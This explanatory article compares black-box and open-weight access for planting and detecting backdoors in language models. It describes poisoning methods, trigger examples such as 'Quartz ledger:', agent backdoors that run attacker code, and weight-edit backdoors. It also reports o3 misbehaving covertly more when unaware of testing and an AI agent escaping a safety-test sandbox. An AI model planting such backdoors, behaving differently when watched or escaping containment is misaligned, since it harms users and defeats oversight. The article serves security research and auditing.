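# Black-box and open-weight models: how access to the weights affects planting and finding backdoors

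## Access to a model, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a machine learning model and that appears only when the input contains a secret signal, called the trigger. On every other input, the model works as its owner expects. The earliest case that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites is from 2013, when Geigel embedded a malicious payload in a neural network's weights that was activated by a particular input sequence.

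How easily one person can plant a backdoor in a model, and how easily another can find it, depends on what access each has to the model. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send it questions through a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produced, are published for anyone to download. Both kinds are common. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* reports that open-weight models made up over half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models) as of April 2025.

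### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The input, whether a picture or a sentence, becomes a list of numbers, and the list passes through a series of layers. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, layer i computes

aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ₋₁ is the list that arrives from the layer before, wᵢ is a table of numbers that multiplies it, bᵢ is a list of numbers added to the result, and φ is a simple non-linear function. The numbers in all the w's and b's together are the weights. The number, size and arrangement of the layers make up the architecture. Whoever has both can run the model without asking anyone.

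Training is the search for good weights. The trainer collects examples with known right answers, defines a loss that measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones, and runs a program that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total loss. Nobody writes rules into the network by hand, and training doesn't explain what each finished weight does. Language models learn the same way. The model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and learns to predict the next one.

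The US standards agency, NIST (2025), divides training into two phases. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task by training it further on data from that task. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model. Pre-training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing power, while fine-tuning can use very little data. One of the experiments below used 171 questions about capital cities.

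### The steps of access

Black-box access, at its most basic, lets an examiner send inputs to a model and read its text outputs, and nothing more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also count as black-box several privileges that ordinary customers never get, including versions of the model saved partway through training and a switch that turns off the input and output filters. Without the switch, the examiner is testing the model and its filters together. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a black-box auditor cannot study a filter separately from the model, so an odd answer could come from either.

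Some services return more than text. To choose a token, a language model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, in the simplest setting by

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and then draws one token from that distribution. A customer who gets only text sees the draw. A customer who also gets the logarithms of the highest probabilities sees part of the distribution, including how close the runner-up came. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked at OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 companies that serve models, and found that 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach (an endpoint is one model as one company serves it) return between 5 and 20 of these values. The extra information is worth a lot. With a one-letter prompt, a few repeated requests and the probabilities for a single token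 of reply, their test could pick up a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. It detects that something changed, though, and gives no hint of what.

A fine-tuning service gives more access. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of its closed model on them, and the customer queries the copy without holding its weights. Token probabilities and fine-tuning services both count as grey-box access, which is more than outputs alone but less than the weights. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on its self-serve platform could no longer begin doing so from 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

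An examiner who has the architecture and all the weights has open-box access, which most papers call white-box access. This examiner can run the model offline as often as the hardware allows, record the activations aᵢ (the intermediate values), compute gradients (how much the output would change if one input or weight changed slightly), and edit or retrain the model. According to Casper and colleagues, gradient-based searches and the study of a network's internal mechanisms both require this level of access.

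Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the examiner can run any procedure on the weights but cannot copy them. A developer could therefore give a chosen examiner nearly all the access that the public has to an open-weight model, and still keep the model closed. Developers rarely do this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside parties often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. That access may also be brief. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

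A suspect model has often been fine-tuned from a known base model, and an examiner who has the weights of both can subtract one from the other. If W is a table of weights in the suspect and W₀ is the same table in the base model, then ΔW = W − W₀ is exactly the change that fine-tuning made. An examiner who has downloaded the suspect may still be unable to do this, since its publisher may not have named the base model, or may have named the wrong one. The examiner also has to trust the base model, because subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common, including any backdoor the base model already had.

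The last step adds the training data and the code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch. With the data, the code and enough computing power, the auditor could try to do so. Open-weight releases usually don't include all of this, so open-weight does not mean open-source. Open-source software comes with the source code from which anyone can rebuild the program, whereas a file of weights is more like the finished program. An OECD paper on AI openness (2025) calls the phrase "open-source AI" a misleading legacy and describes degrees of openness based on how many components a developer releases.

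### Where the terms slip

Papers define black-, grey- and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues treat fine-tuning on the examiner's own data as grey-box, and reserve white-box for examiners who can also choose the loss. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box", with training data and documentation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, write for people who investigate incidents. Their grey-box investigator is a company that has the logs and prompts of a model it bought from another company. Their white-box investigator also has the training data, which white-box access typically excludes in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. A claim that a test works "with white-box access" can therefore mean quite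 different things.

More confusingly, the same terms can describe the access of either the attacker or the person looking for a backdoor. NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, and one who knows the model and its parameters but not the data is a gray-box attacker. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also uses the terms for the attacker, and its black-box attacker cannot see the target model and practises on a substitute model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead uses black-box and white-box for the detection power of the user who looks for a backdoor, and notes in a footnote that this departs from what is perhaps typical in the literature. So a person who has downloaded an open-weight model without its training data is a gray-box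 attacker in NIST's scheme and a white-box detector in Goldwasser's. From here on, black-box, grey-box and open-box describe the examiner's access unless the text explicitly refers to an attacker's.

"Black box" is also used as a criticism. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses the term for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Publishing a model's weights means it is no longer proprietary in this sense, but does not make it any less complicated.

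### The "Quartz ledger:" model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. Khilar fine-tuned small open-weight language models, mainly from the SmolLM2 family, to answer questions about capital cities, some of which include a guess from the user. If the user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, a clean model still answers Lima. Khilar then poisoned the training data by starting an eighth of the examples with a short phrase, in one version "Quartz ledger:", and making their target answers agree with the user's guess. After training on that mixture, the model still answers Lima to the Peru question, but answers Quito if the phrase comes first.

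The phrase is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on, repeating the user's mistake, is the payload. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Khilar measured it on 96 prompts, and a working backdoor scores close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly, here about 0.88 on another 96 prompts. The attacker needs a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy, because an owner would notice a drop in accuracy. An examiner can measure clean accuracy with ordinary test questions but needs the trigger to measure attack success rate.

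Guessing the trigger is infeasible. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings alone. Khilar nonetheless recovered the token "ledger" by comparing the weights with those of the base model, without running the suspect model.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes two other ways to build a backdoor. An attacker can train the model on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, with one part of the loss preserving normal behaviour and another enforcing the triggered behaviour, or edit the weights directly. Triggers vary more than payloads in how difficult they are for an examiner. A trigger may be several short strings scattered across a conversation. *You Are the Trigger* cites a case in which the trigger is fine-tuning the model, and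 no one could find a trigger of that kind by typing prompts into the published version.

### BadNets

Many later papers start from a 2017 experiment in which Gu and colleagues trained a network to sort American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They poisoned the training set by labelling stop signs with a sticker as speed limits. They trained a separate network for each of three stickers, a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, all about the size of a Post-it note. The networks misread 90.3, 94.2 and 93.7 percent of the stickered stop signs as speed limits, respectively. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for an unpoisoned network. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95 percent confidence.

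With the bomb sticker as the trigger, the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3 to 76.3 percent, which a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed. The customer in the paper's scenario, however, accepts any model whose overall accuracy on held-out examples exceeds a threshold. This customer has the weights, and so has open-box access, but runs only a test that a black-box examiner could also run.

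Gu and colleagues also simulated a second user who downloads the poisoned network, unaware of the backdoor, and retrains its last layers on Swedish signs. The retrained network reached 74.9 percent accuracy on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7 percent of an equivalent network trained without poisoned data. When the signs carried the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6 percent, while the unpoisoned network's was 70.2 percent. The backdoor was weaker after the retraining but still worked.

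### Who is involved

The original developer trains the model and starts with full access to its data, code and weights. The developer may also be the attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a firm to train a loan classifier. The firm builds in a backdoor, then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which few digits of their application to change to guarantee approval.

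An honest developer can still ship a model with a backdoor if a data poisoner, someone who controls part of the training data, has planted one. The poisoner may have no control over anything else, including the weights and the training run.

A modifier takes an open-weight model, fine-tunes or edits it, and publishes the result for others to download, as the attacker does in the Swedish experiment. An outsider cannot do this to a closed model without stealing or otherwise obtaining its weights.

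The host runs the model and sells its outputs. A closed model's host is usually the developer or a partner, but any company with the hardware can host an open-weight model, and its customers have to trust that it serves the published file. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months and logged likely changes, including nine across 14 endpoints at one provider, Fireworks. New hardware is one of many possible causes of such a change. A host can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In 2025, the Grok chatbot on the platform X ran three times with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's text. Grok's owner, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

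The examiner is whoever wants to know whether the model is safe to use, and a model can have several examiners at once. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The advisory firm that deployed it has logs and prompts, while a regulator has only inputs and outputs. Only the provider, which has the weights and training data, can test whether a poisoned fine-tuning set was to blame. If the assistant had run on an open-weight model, the firm and the regulator could also have examined the published weights, but they would still have lacked the training data and would have had to establish that the published file was the one in use.

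## Three views of what open weights change

In early July 2026, an AI agent built on OpenAI's closed models escaped the sandbox of a safety test and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts thousands of models. Shivam writes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that the incident became part of a debate among US officials about restricting open-weight models, although a closed model had caused it.

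Most of the arguments in the debate over open weights were about misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses a model to write malware or design a pathogen, whereas the victim of a backdoor is the user. The arguments still apply to backdoors, though some apply better than others. Some people think publishing the weights mainly helps those looking for backdoors, and some think it mainly helps those planting them. Others think openness matters much less than who trained the model and whether anyone can check.

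### Open weights help the defender

The most detailed argument for looking inside models dates from 2024, when, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models could only query them and read some documentation. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can try every possible input, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter and will miss any failures that those inputs don't reveal, including backdoors. Finding the trigger proves that there is a backdoor, but failing to find it shows only that the inputs tried so far were clean. No finite number of queries can rule out a backdoor without some further assumption about the model.

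With the weights, an auditor can also use gradients to search for inputs that produce a chosen behaviour, instead of trying them blindly. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box methods are indirect versions of this search. Some estimate the gradient from many queries. Others develop an attack on an open model and then try it on the closed one, which is how researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

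Words can't be changed by small amounts, but the activations inside the network can, so an auditor may skip the input and search for an internal state that makes the model misbehave. This is called a latent space attack. Casper and colleagues recommend it for backdoors in particular, arguing that some failures are easier to find in the model's more abstract representations. A successful search shows that the model contains the bad behaviour, but doesn't necessarily reveal the trigger.

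Casper and colleagues also give an example similar to Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" model, which repeated the user's mistakes. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to the politics of the person it is talking to. By querying the model, the auditor can only collect examples of even-handed answers. With the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to guess from the model's internal state whether the user seems conservative or liberal. If that turns out to be impossible, the model has no such information to act on, which is much stronger evidence that it doesn't pander. The same reasoning would work for a trigger, except that the auditor would need some triggered inputs to train the classifier and doesn't have them. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and that nobody had yet done a thorough analysis of this kind on a large model.

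Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. A bad answer definitely came from the model, whereas evidence from the model's internals is open to interpretation. The same questions also work on any model, however its developer trained it, and are easy enough to repeat. These are good reasons to query a model, which an auditor with the weights can also do, but they don't show that queries would find a backdoor. Cen and Alur agree that black-box audits have blind spots, including the developer's intentions, so even an auditor who found a strange behaviour by querying might be unable to say whether somebody had put it there on purpose.

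A newer argument is that models can behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which the model speculated about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Reading the reasoning isn't enough to catch this, because a model can be aware of a test without writing so. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, measurements of the activations found signs of test awareness 6.5 percent of the time, against 0.8 percent in what the model wrote. This behaviour isn't a backdoor, because nobody planted it, but to an examiner who can only send prompts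 it looks much like a backdoor triggered by the absence of a test.

Another advantage of downloading the weights is that, as Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* puts it, "the underlying weights remain fixed". A hosted model can change without notice, as Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring showed, so last month's examination may be of a model that nobody uses any more. Compressing downloaded weights or running them with different software can still alter the answers, but the owner makes those changes and knows about them. The owner can also test the same file years later with a method that didn't exist when the model came out.

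The last argument for open weights is that more people can examine the models. Microsoft, NVIDIA and others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July 2026. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed models. The signatories warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a broad community can examine open ones, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* adds that people who depend on AI should be able to "understand and secure what they are running".

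The signatories compare this with open-source software, where public code has often turned out safer than secret code. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody can read weights the way programmers read source code. Thousands of people may download a model without any of them testing it for backdoors. The customer in BadNets also had the weights, but checked only the model's accuracy. Having more people examine a model helps only if they have a test that works.

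### Opening a closed model to an invited examiner

Casper and colleagues were arguing about what auditors should get, which is a separate matter from what developers should publish. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to let an auditor into a model that stays closed:

- **Remote access.** The auditor gets de facto white-box access through a service that the developer runs. In one variant the auditor writes the tests on a mock version of the model, then submits them to run on the real one. The service has to be careful about what it returns, because the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the weights.
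- **A secure room.** The auditor works with the model at the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.
- **Contracts and law.** Confidentiality clauses and independence rules bind the auditor, as they already do in financial auditing.

Developers have moved some way towards this. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites tests by the American and British government institutes, and pilots with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, as examples of deeper access than usual. It is less clear how deep that access goes. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators receive weights for certain high-stakes tests. The two statements are probably compatible, because Trask and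 colleagues add that this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees.

In their own project, by contrast, outside evaluators tested Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in the summer of 2026 inside a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt whatever they are working on, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chips also produce a signed fingerprint of the software they are running. Google sends in the weights and the evaluators send in their test questions only after each side has checked the fingerprint. No code runs until both sides have approved it. AVERI brought one set of questions and Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought another, and Google saw neither.

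The protection was incomplete. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the system still contained some proprietary Google code that the evaluators couldn't inspect, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. AVERI knew about this code and accepted it. The collaboration published the method but no score for the model.

For backdoors, the pilot matters more as a precedent than as a test. The evaluators sent prompts and read answers, so their access was black-box. Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from tuning the model to pass them, but someone who has hidden a good trigger doesn't need to know them. In principle, the evaluators' code could also measure activations or run a gradient search inside the enclave, if the developer approved it. Evaluators of an open-weight model need none of these arrangements, because they can, in the words of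 Trask and colleagues, "simply download the weights".

An invited auditor may also see material that isn't published with open weights. In July 2026 Apollo Research called for outside assessment of whole training runs, including versions of the model saved partway through, the training data, and records of how the developer responded to warning signs. An auditor with the training data can look for poisoned examples directly, so a closed model could be examined more thoroughly than an open one.

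When a model is closed, the developer chooses who audits it, and a developer who has planted a backdoor isn't likely to pick the auditor best placed to find it. Publishing the weights takes that choice away, and the law may also limit it. An Illinois act signed in July 2026 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. These are compliance audits, though, and the developer still commissions them. In the European Union, the Commission can demand access to general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

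### Open weights help the attacker

Dario Amodei published a reply days after the open letter came out. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models and hadn't signed the letter. Amodei agreed with much of it and opposed a ban on open-weight models, but wrote that they potentially carry a higher risk, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He also rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

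There is little dispute that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, but people disagree about how much this matters. The signatories of the letter Microsoft published concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The UK AI Security Institute says open-weight models offer transparency and allow widespread red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but warns that they can also spread harmful capabilities irreversibly.

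Some of the argument is specific to misuse. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" because anyone with the file can remove them. That is a serious problem if the person with the file intends harm. A company that downloads a model to sort its invoices has no wish to remove the safeguards, and its risk is that someone else tampered with the file before the download.

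Planting a backdoor in an open-weight model need not be difficult. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide one in a model published by Alibaba. If someone uploads such a model under a plausible name, the original developer may never hear of it. With a closed model, outsiders have no weights file to alter.

Open weights also make a backdoored model harder to recall. If a closed model turns out to have a backdoor, its developer can replace it on the servers for every customer. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a clean version and a warning, but old copies, and everything built from them, stay in use until each owner acts. On the other hand, a closed model with a backdoor exposes all its customers at once, and none of them can look for it. The open letter's signatories similarly call a few dominant closed models "single points of failure".

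Published weights also give attackers and defenders a model to practise on. An attacker can train a backdoor into it, test it privately against every public detection method, and retrain until none of them finds the backdoor. A defender can use the same weights to develop better detection methods. It's hard to say in general who gains more.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with the degree of openness depending on a risk assessment. Anthropic wants testing to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Good enough tests might catch a backdoor already present at release, but they can't catch one that someone adds later by modifying the model.

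### Who trained the model matters more

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that receives its loan classifier with the weights included and can study it for as long as it likes. The bank still can't rule out a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one for some training methods. They conclude that whenever someone uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer, the risk of a planted backdoor "must be assumed".

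Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test. The starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has to provide the evidence. Most audits presume that a model is clean until a test shows otherwise. If Goldwasser and colleagues are right, a model from an untrusted trainer should be presumed to have a backdoor, and passing a test would not overturn that presumption. The evidence would have to come from how the trainer made the model, such as a proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure honestly.

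Their conclusion is broader than their proofs. The construction that works on any classifier hides the backdoor only from someone who can query the model but not see its weights. The constructions that hide it from someone who has the weights cover two training methods, both much simpler than the training of a modern language model.

Industry offers a more practical version of the same view. In October 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes the paper's main claim: "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". The two companies argue that risk also depends on what the model is for and what safeguards surround it. A closed model frequently comes with guardrails and monitoring from its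 provider, while an open one often comes without them, so whoever runs it has to supply them. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves.

Microsoft and NVIDIA both signed the July letter, so they evidently see no conflict between favouring open weights and thinking that openness does little to determine a model's safety. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, from the same month, safety depends on factors such as permissions, logs and evaluation, "not just on whether model weights are open or closed". Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that by December the two companies' list of risks had become part of a public index that scores both open and closed models. The index tests models with harmful and legitimate requests, so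 a backdoored model would score as if it had no backdoor unless those requests included its trigger.

It can be hard to tell who trained a model, because its publisher may have started from someone else's. Cisco (2026) calls labels such as "open-weight" and "Chinese-developed" "incomplete proxies" for a model's technical origin and behaviour. Access to the weights doesn't reveal the training history either. Researchers at the security company F5, quoted by Help Net Security, note that users of Chinese open-weight models have no guarantee about how the models were trained.

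Even if provenance is what counts, different parts of it are hard to establish for open and closed models. Someone who has downloaded a model can compare the file with the one its developer published, while a customer of a closed service has to take the provider's word about which model it is running. But the provider is easier to identify and hold responsible than an anonymous account that uploaded a file.

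### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement comes down to questions that experiments or proofs can answer.

The case against publishing a model's weights is strongest if outsiders need them to insert a backdoor. If outsiders can insert one into a closed model by poisoning the data its developer collects, or through a fine-tuning service, keeping the weights private protects customers less than it seems to.

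Casper and colleagues show that queries can't prove a model is free of backdoors, but their argument doesn't establish how often queries find a real one. Attackers' actual triggers might be easier to find than a random string, or a backdoored model might show other signs. If queries usually find backdoors, customers of closed models are in a better position than the letter's signatories suggest.

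The case for open weights depends on tests that can find backdoors without knowing the trigger, that ordinary users can afford, and that still work once attackers know about them.

If the impossibility proofs extend to large language models trained in the usual way, access to the weights would not be enough to rule out a backdoor. If the proofs apply only to simple models and special training methods, better tests are still worth pursuing.

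Signed files, training records and proofs of honest training could all substitute for a test that detects backdoors, since no such test exists. Goldwasser and colleagues' remedy requires the trainer to prove that it ran an agreed procedure. That suits a customer who is only renting computing power, but is much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise, as almost everyone who uses a large language model does.

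## Who can insert a backdoor into a closed model and into an open one

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without having its weights. Developers of both closed and open-weight models train on text from the public web, where anyone can post poisoned examples. Employees and intruders can tamper with either kind of model from inside the developer's systems, and a hosting company can tamper with any model it serves. Publishing the weights also lets anyone alter the model and upload the altered copy under a similar name.

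### Poisoning public text

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1 percent. That would be an impractical amount of text for a large model, so the risk seemed to shrink as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also tried some other amounts of clean text and ran every set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

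The payload was gibberish, which is easy to measure in a model that has had no fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. The perplexity of a text of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) Σₖ log P(tₖ))

where P(tₖ) is the probability that the model gave to the k-th token. Fluent text has low perplexity and random text has high perplexity, and an increase of more than 50 counted as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was over 200 at every size, although the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of its training text.

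A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. Anthropic wrote in its account of the project that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also thought attackers' main obstacle had always been getting any particular page into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, where the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

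In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which could easily occur on that company's machines without anyone planting it.

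In the largest model, 92.7 percent of prompts with this trigger produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 51.9 percent in the middle model and 13.1 percent in the smallest. A rare string of characters worked much less well as a trigger, reaching 10.5 percent in the largest model. The poisoned models never produced the command on ordinary command-line requests. Allowing 32 attempts makes the success rate look high, because a model that gave the command on only 8 percent of attempts at every prompt would score about 93 percent. But even 8 percent would be serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day.

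Hu and colleagues' poisoning rate of 0.1 percent is about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the volume of Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates, and their largest model still sometimes gave the command at 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens. So about as much poison as Souly and colleagues used can apparently plant a more harmful payload, at least weakly.

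Both groups put the poison straight into the training data. A real attacker would have to post it online and hope that a developer collected it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on other people's websites as a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes filters)

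= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

They got the first figure by looking for comment systems on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several open training sets. For the other two, they replaced the real comments in saved copies of the pages with their own text, then ran the copies through the published software that prepares such training sets. At 0.13 percent, an attacker who wanted 250 documents included would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues put the range at 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider that feasible with automated commenting. They used the same method to rule out online advertisements, because the crawler doesn't save their text.

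The estimate comes from open training sets, whose filters are public. Developers of closed models may filter more or less strictly. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues had planted, but about two-thirds of the planted false or slanted claims remained.

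It isn't clear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40 percent of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found the backdoor strongest in their largest model. The two results may both be right, because a slight preference between companies is a very different payload from a command tied to a trigger. We can't infer much from either result about a model hundreds of times larger.

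If the poisoning works, it affects everyone who uses the model, whether closed or open, because keeping the weights private doesn't keep poisoned data out of training. The attacker can't choose which developer trains on the data, but several may use the same archive, so one campaign could affect several models.

### Insiders and intruders

Someone who works for the developer can add poisoned examples directly to the training data. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* that most research assumes an outside attacker, who has to limit the poison, typically to 5 percent of the data or less, so that the developer won't notice. A developer who is the attacker has no such limit. In more than 1,000 evaluations, they built backdoors that slanted a model's answers on a chosen topic, some of them with the topic itself as the trigger. They found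 it easier to make a model hostile to something than favourable to it. A malicious developer can also use the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, which come with a proof that the backdoor is hard to find.

An intruder may be able to plant a backdoor without training the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the researchers did this by changing fewer than ten dormant neurons, parts of the network that rarely activate. In one example, a change of date triggered the backdoor, and an agent doing a routine task then downloaded and ran the attacker's code. The attacker has to be able to overwrite the stored weights. Microsoft notes that a hijacked account, a compromised development pipeline or a breach of the storage system could allow this, even for models that a company built itself.

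Intruders have already gained access to some developers' systems. *Код червя Shai-Hulud опубликовали на GitHub* (2026), an article in the Russian computer-security magazine Xakep, describes a campaign in May 2026 that infected hundreds of software packages, including some from the French developer Mistral AI. The infected releases carried valid signatures because the attackers had published them through the projects' own pipelines. The attackers then offered about 450 stolen Mistral repositories for $25,000, claiming that they included code for training models. Mistral confirmed that some of its packages had been infected, but said its main repositories and research environments were unaffected. OpenAI said the attackers had stolen credentials and a limited amount of source code through two employees' accounts. Xakep doesn't report tampering with any model, but anyone who wants to overwrite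 a closed model's weights would need this sort of access to the developer's systems.

An insider or intruder who inserts a backdoor reaches all the developer's customers and, if the model is open-weight, everyone who downloads the official file. The main difference is the evidence left behind, because thousands of people may keep copies of an altered open-weight file, while someone who altered a closed model could restore the original weights afterwards.

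### Hosts

A host can change what its customers get, as the Grok incidents showed. It could also give one customer an altered model and everyone else, including an examiner, the clean one. Altering a copy would take the host no more resources than it takes a stranger, and changing the instructions takes almost none.

A closed model has few hosts, while an open-weight model may have dozens, some of them little-known. But a customer with the hardware can avoid them all by running the open-weight model privately.

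A backdoor could also be inserted on a platform that stores model files. In July 2026, an AI agent that had escaped from a safety test broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that the dataset exploited two ways of running code in the system that processes uploads. An intruder with enough access to such a platform could replace the stored models with backdoored ones. This would affect even people who took care to download from the developer's own page, unless they also checked a signature on the file.

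### Customers of fine-tuning services

Souly and colleagues also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in a closed model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which learned to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. As in pre-training, the result depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In the same experiment on an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

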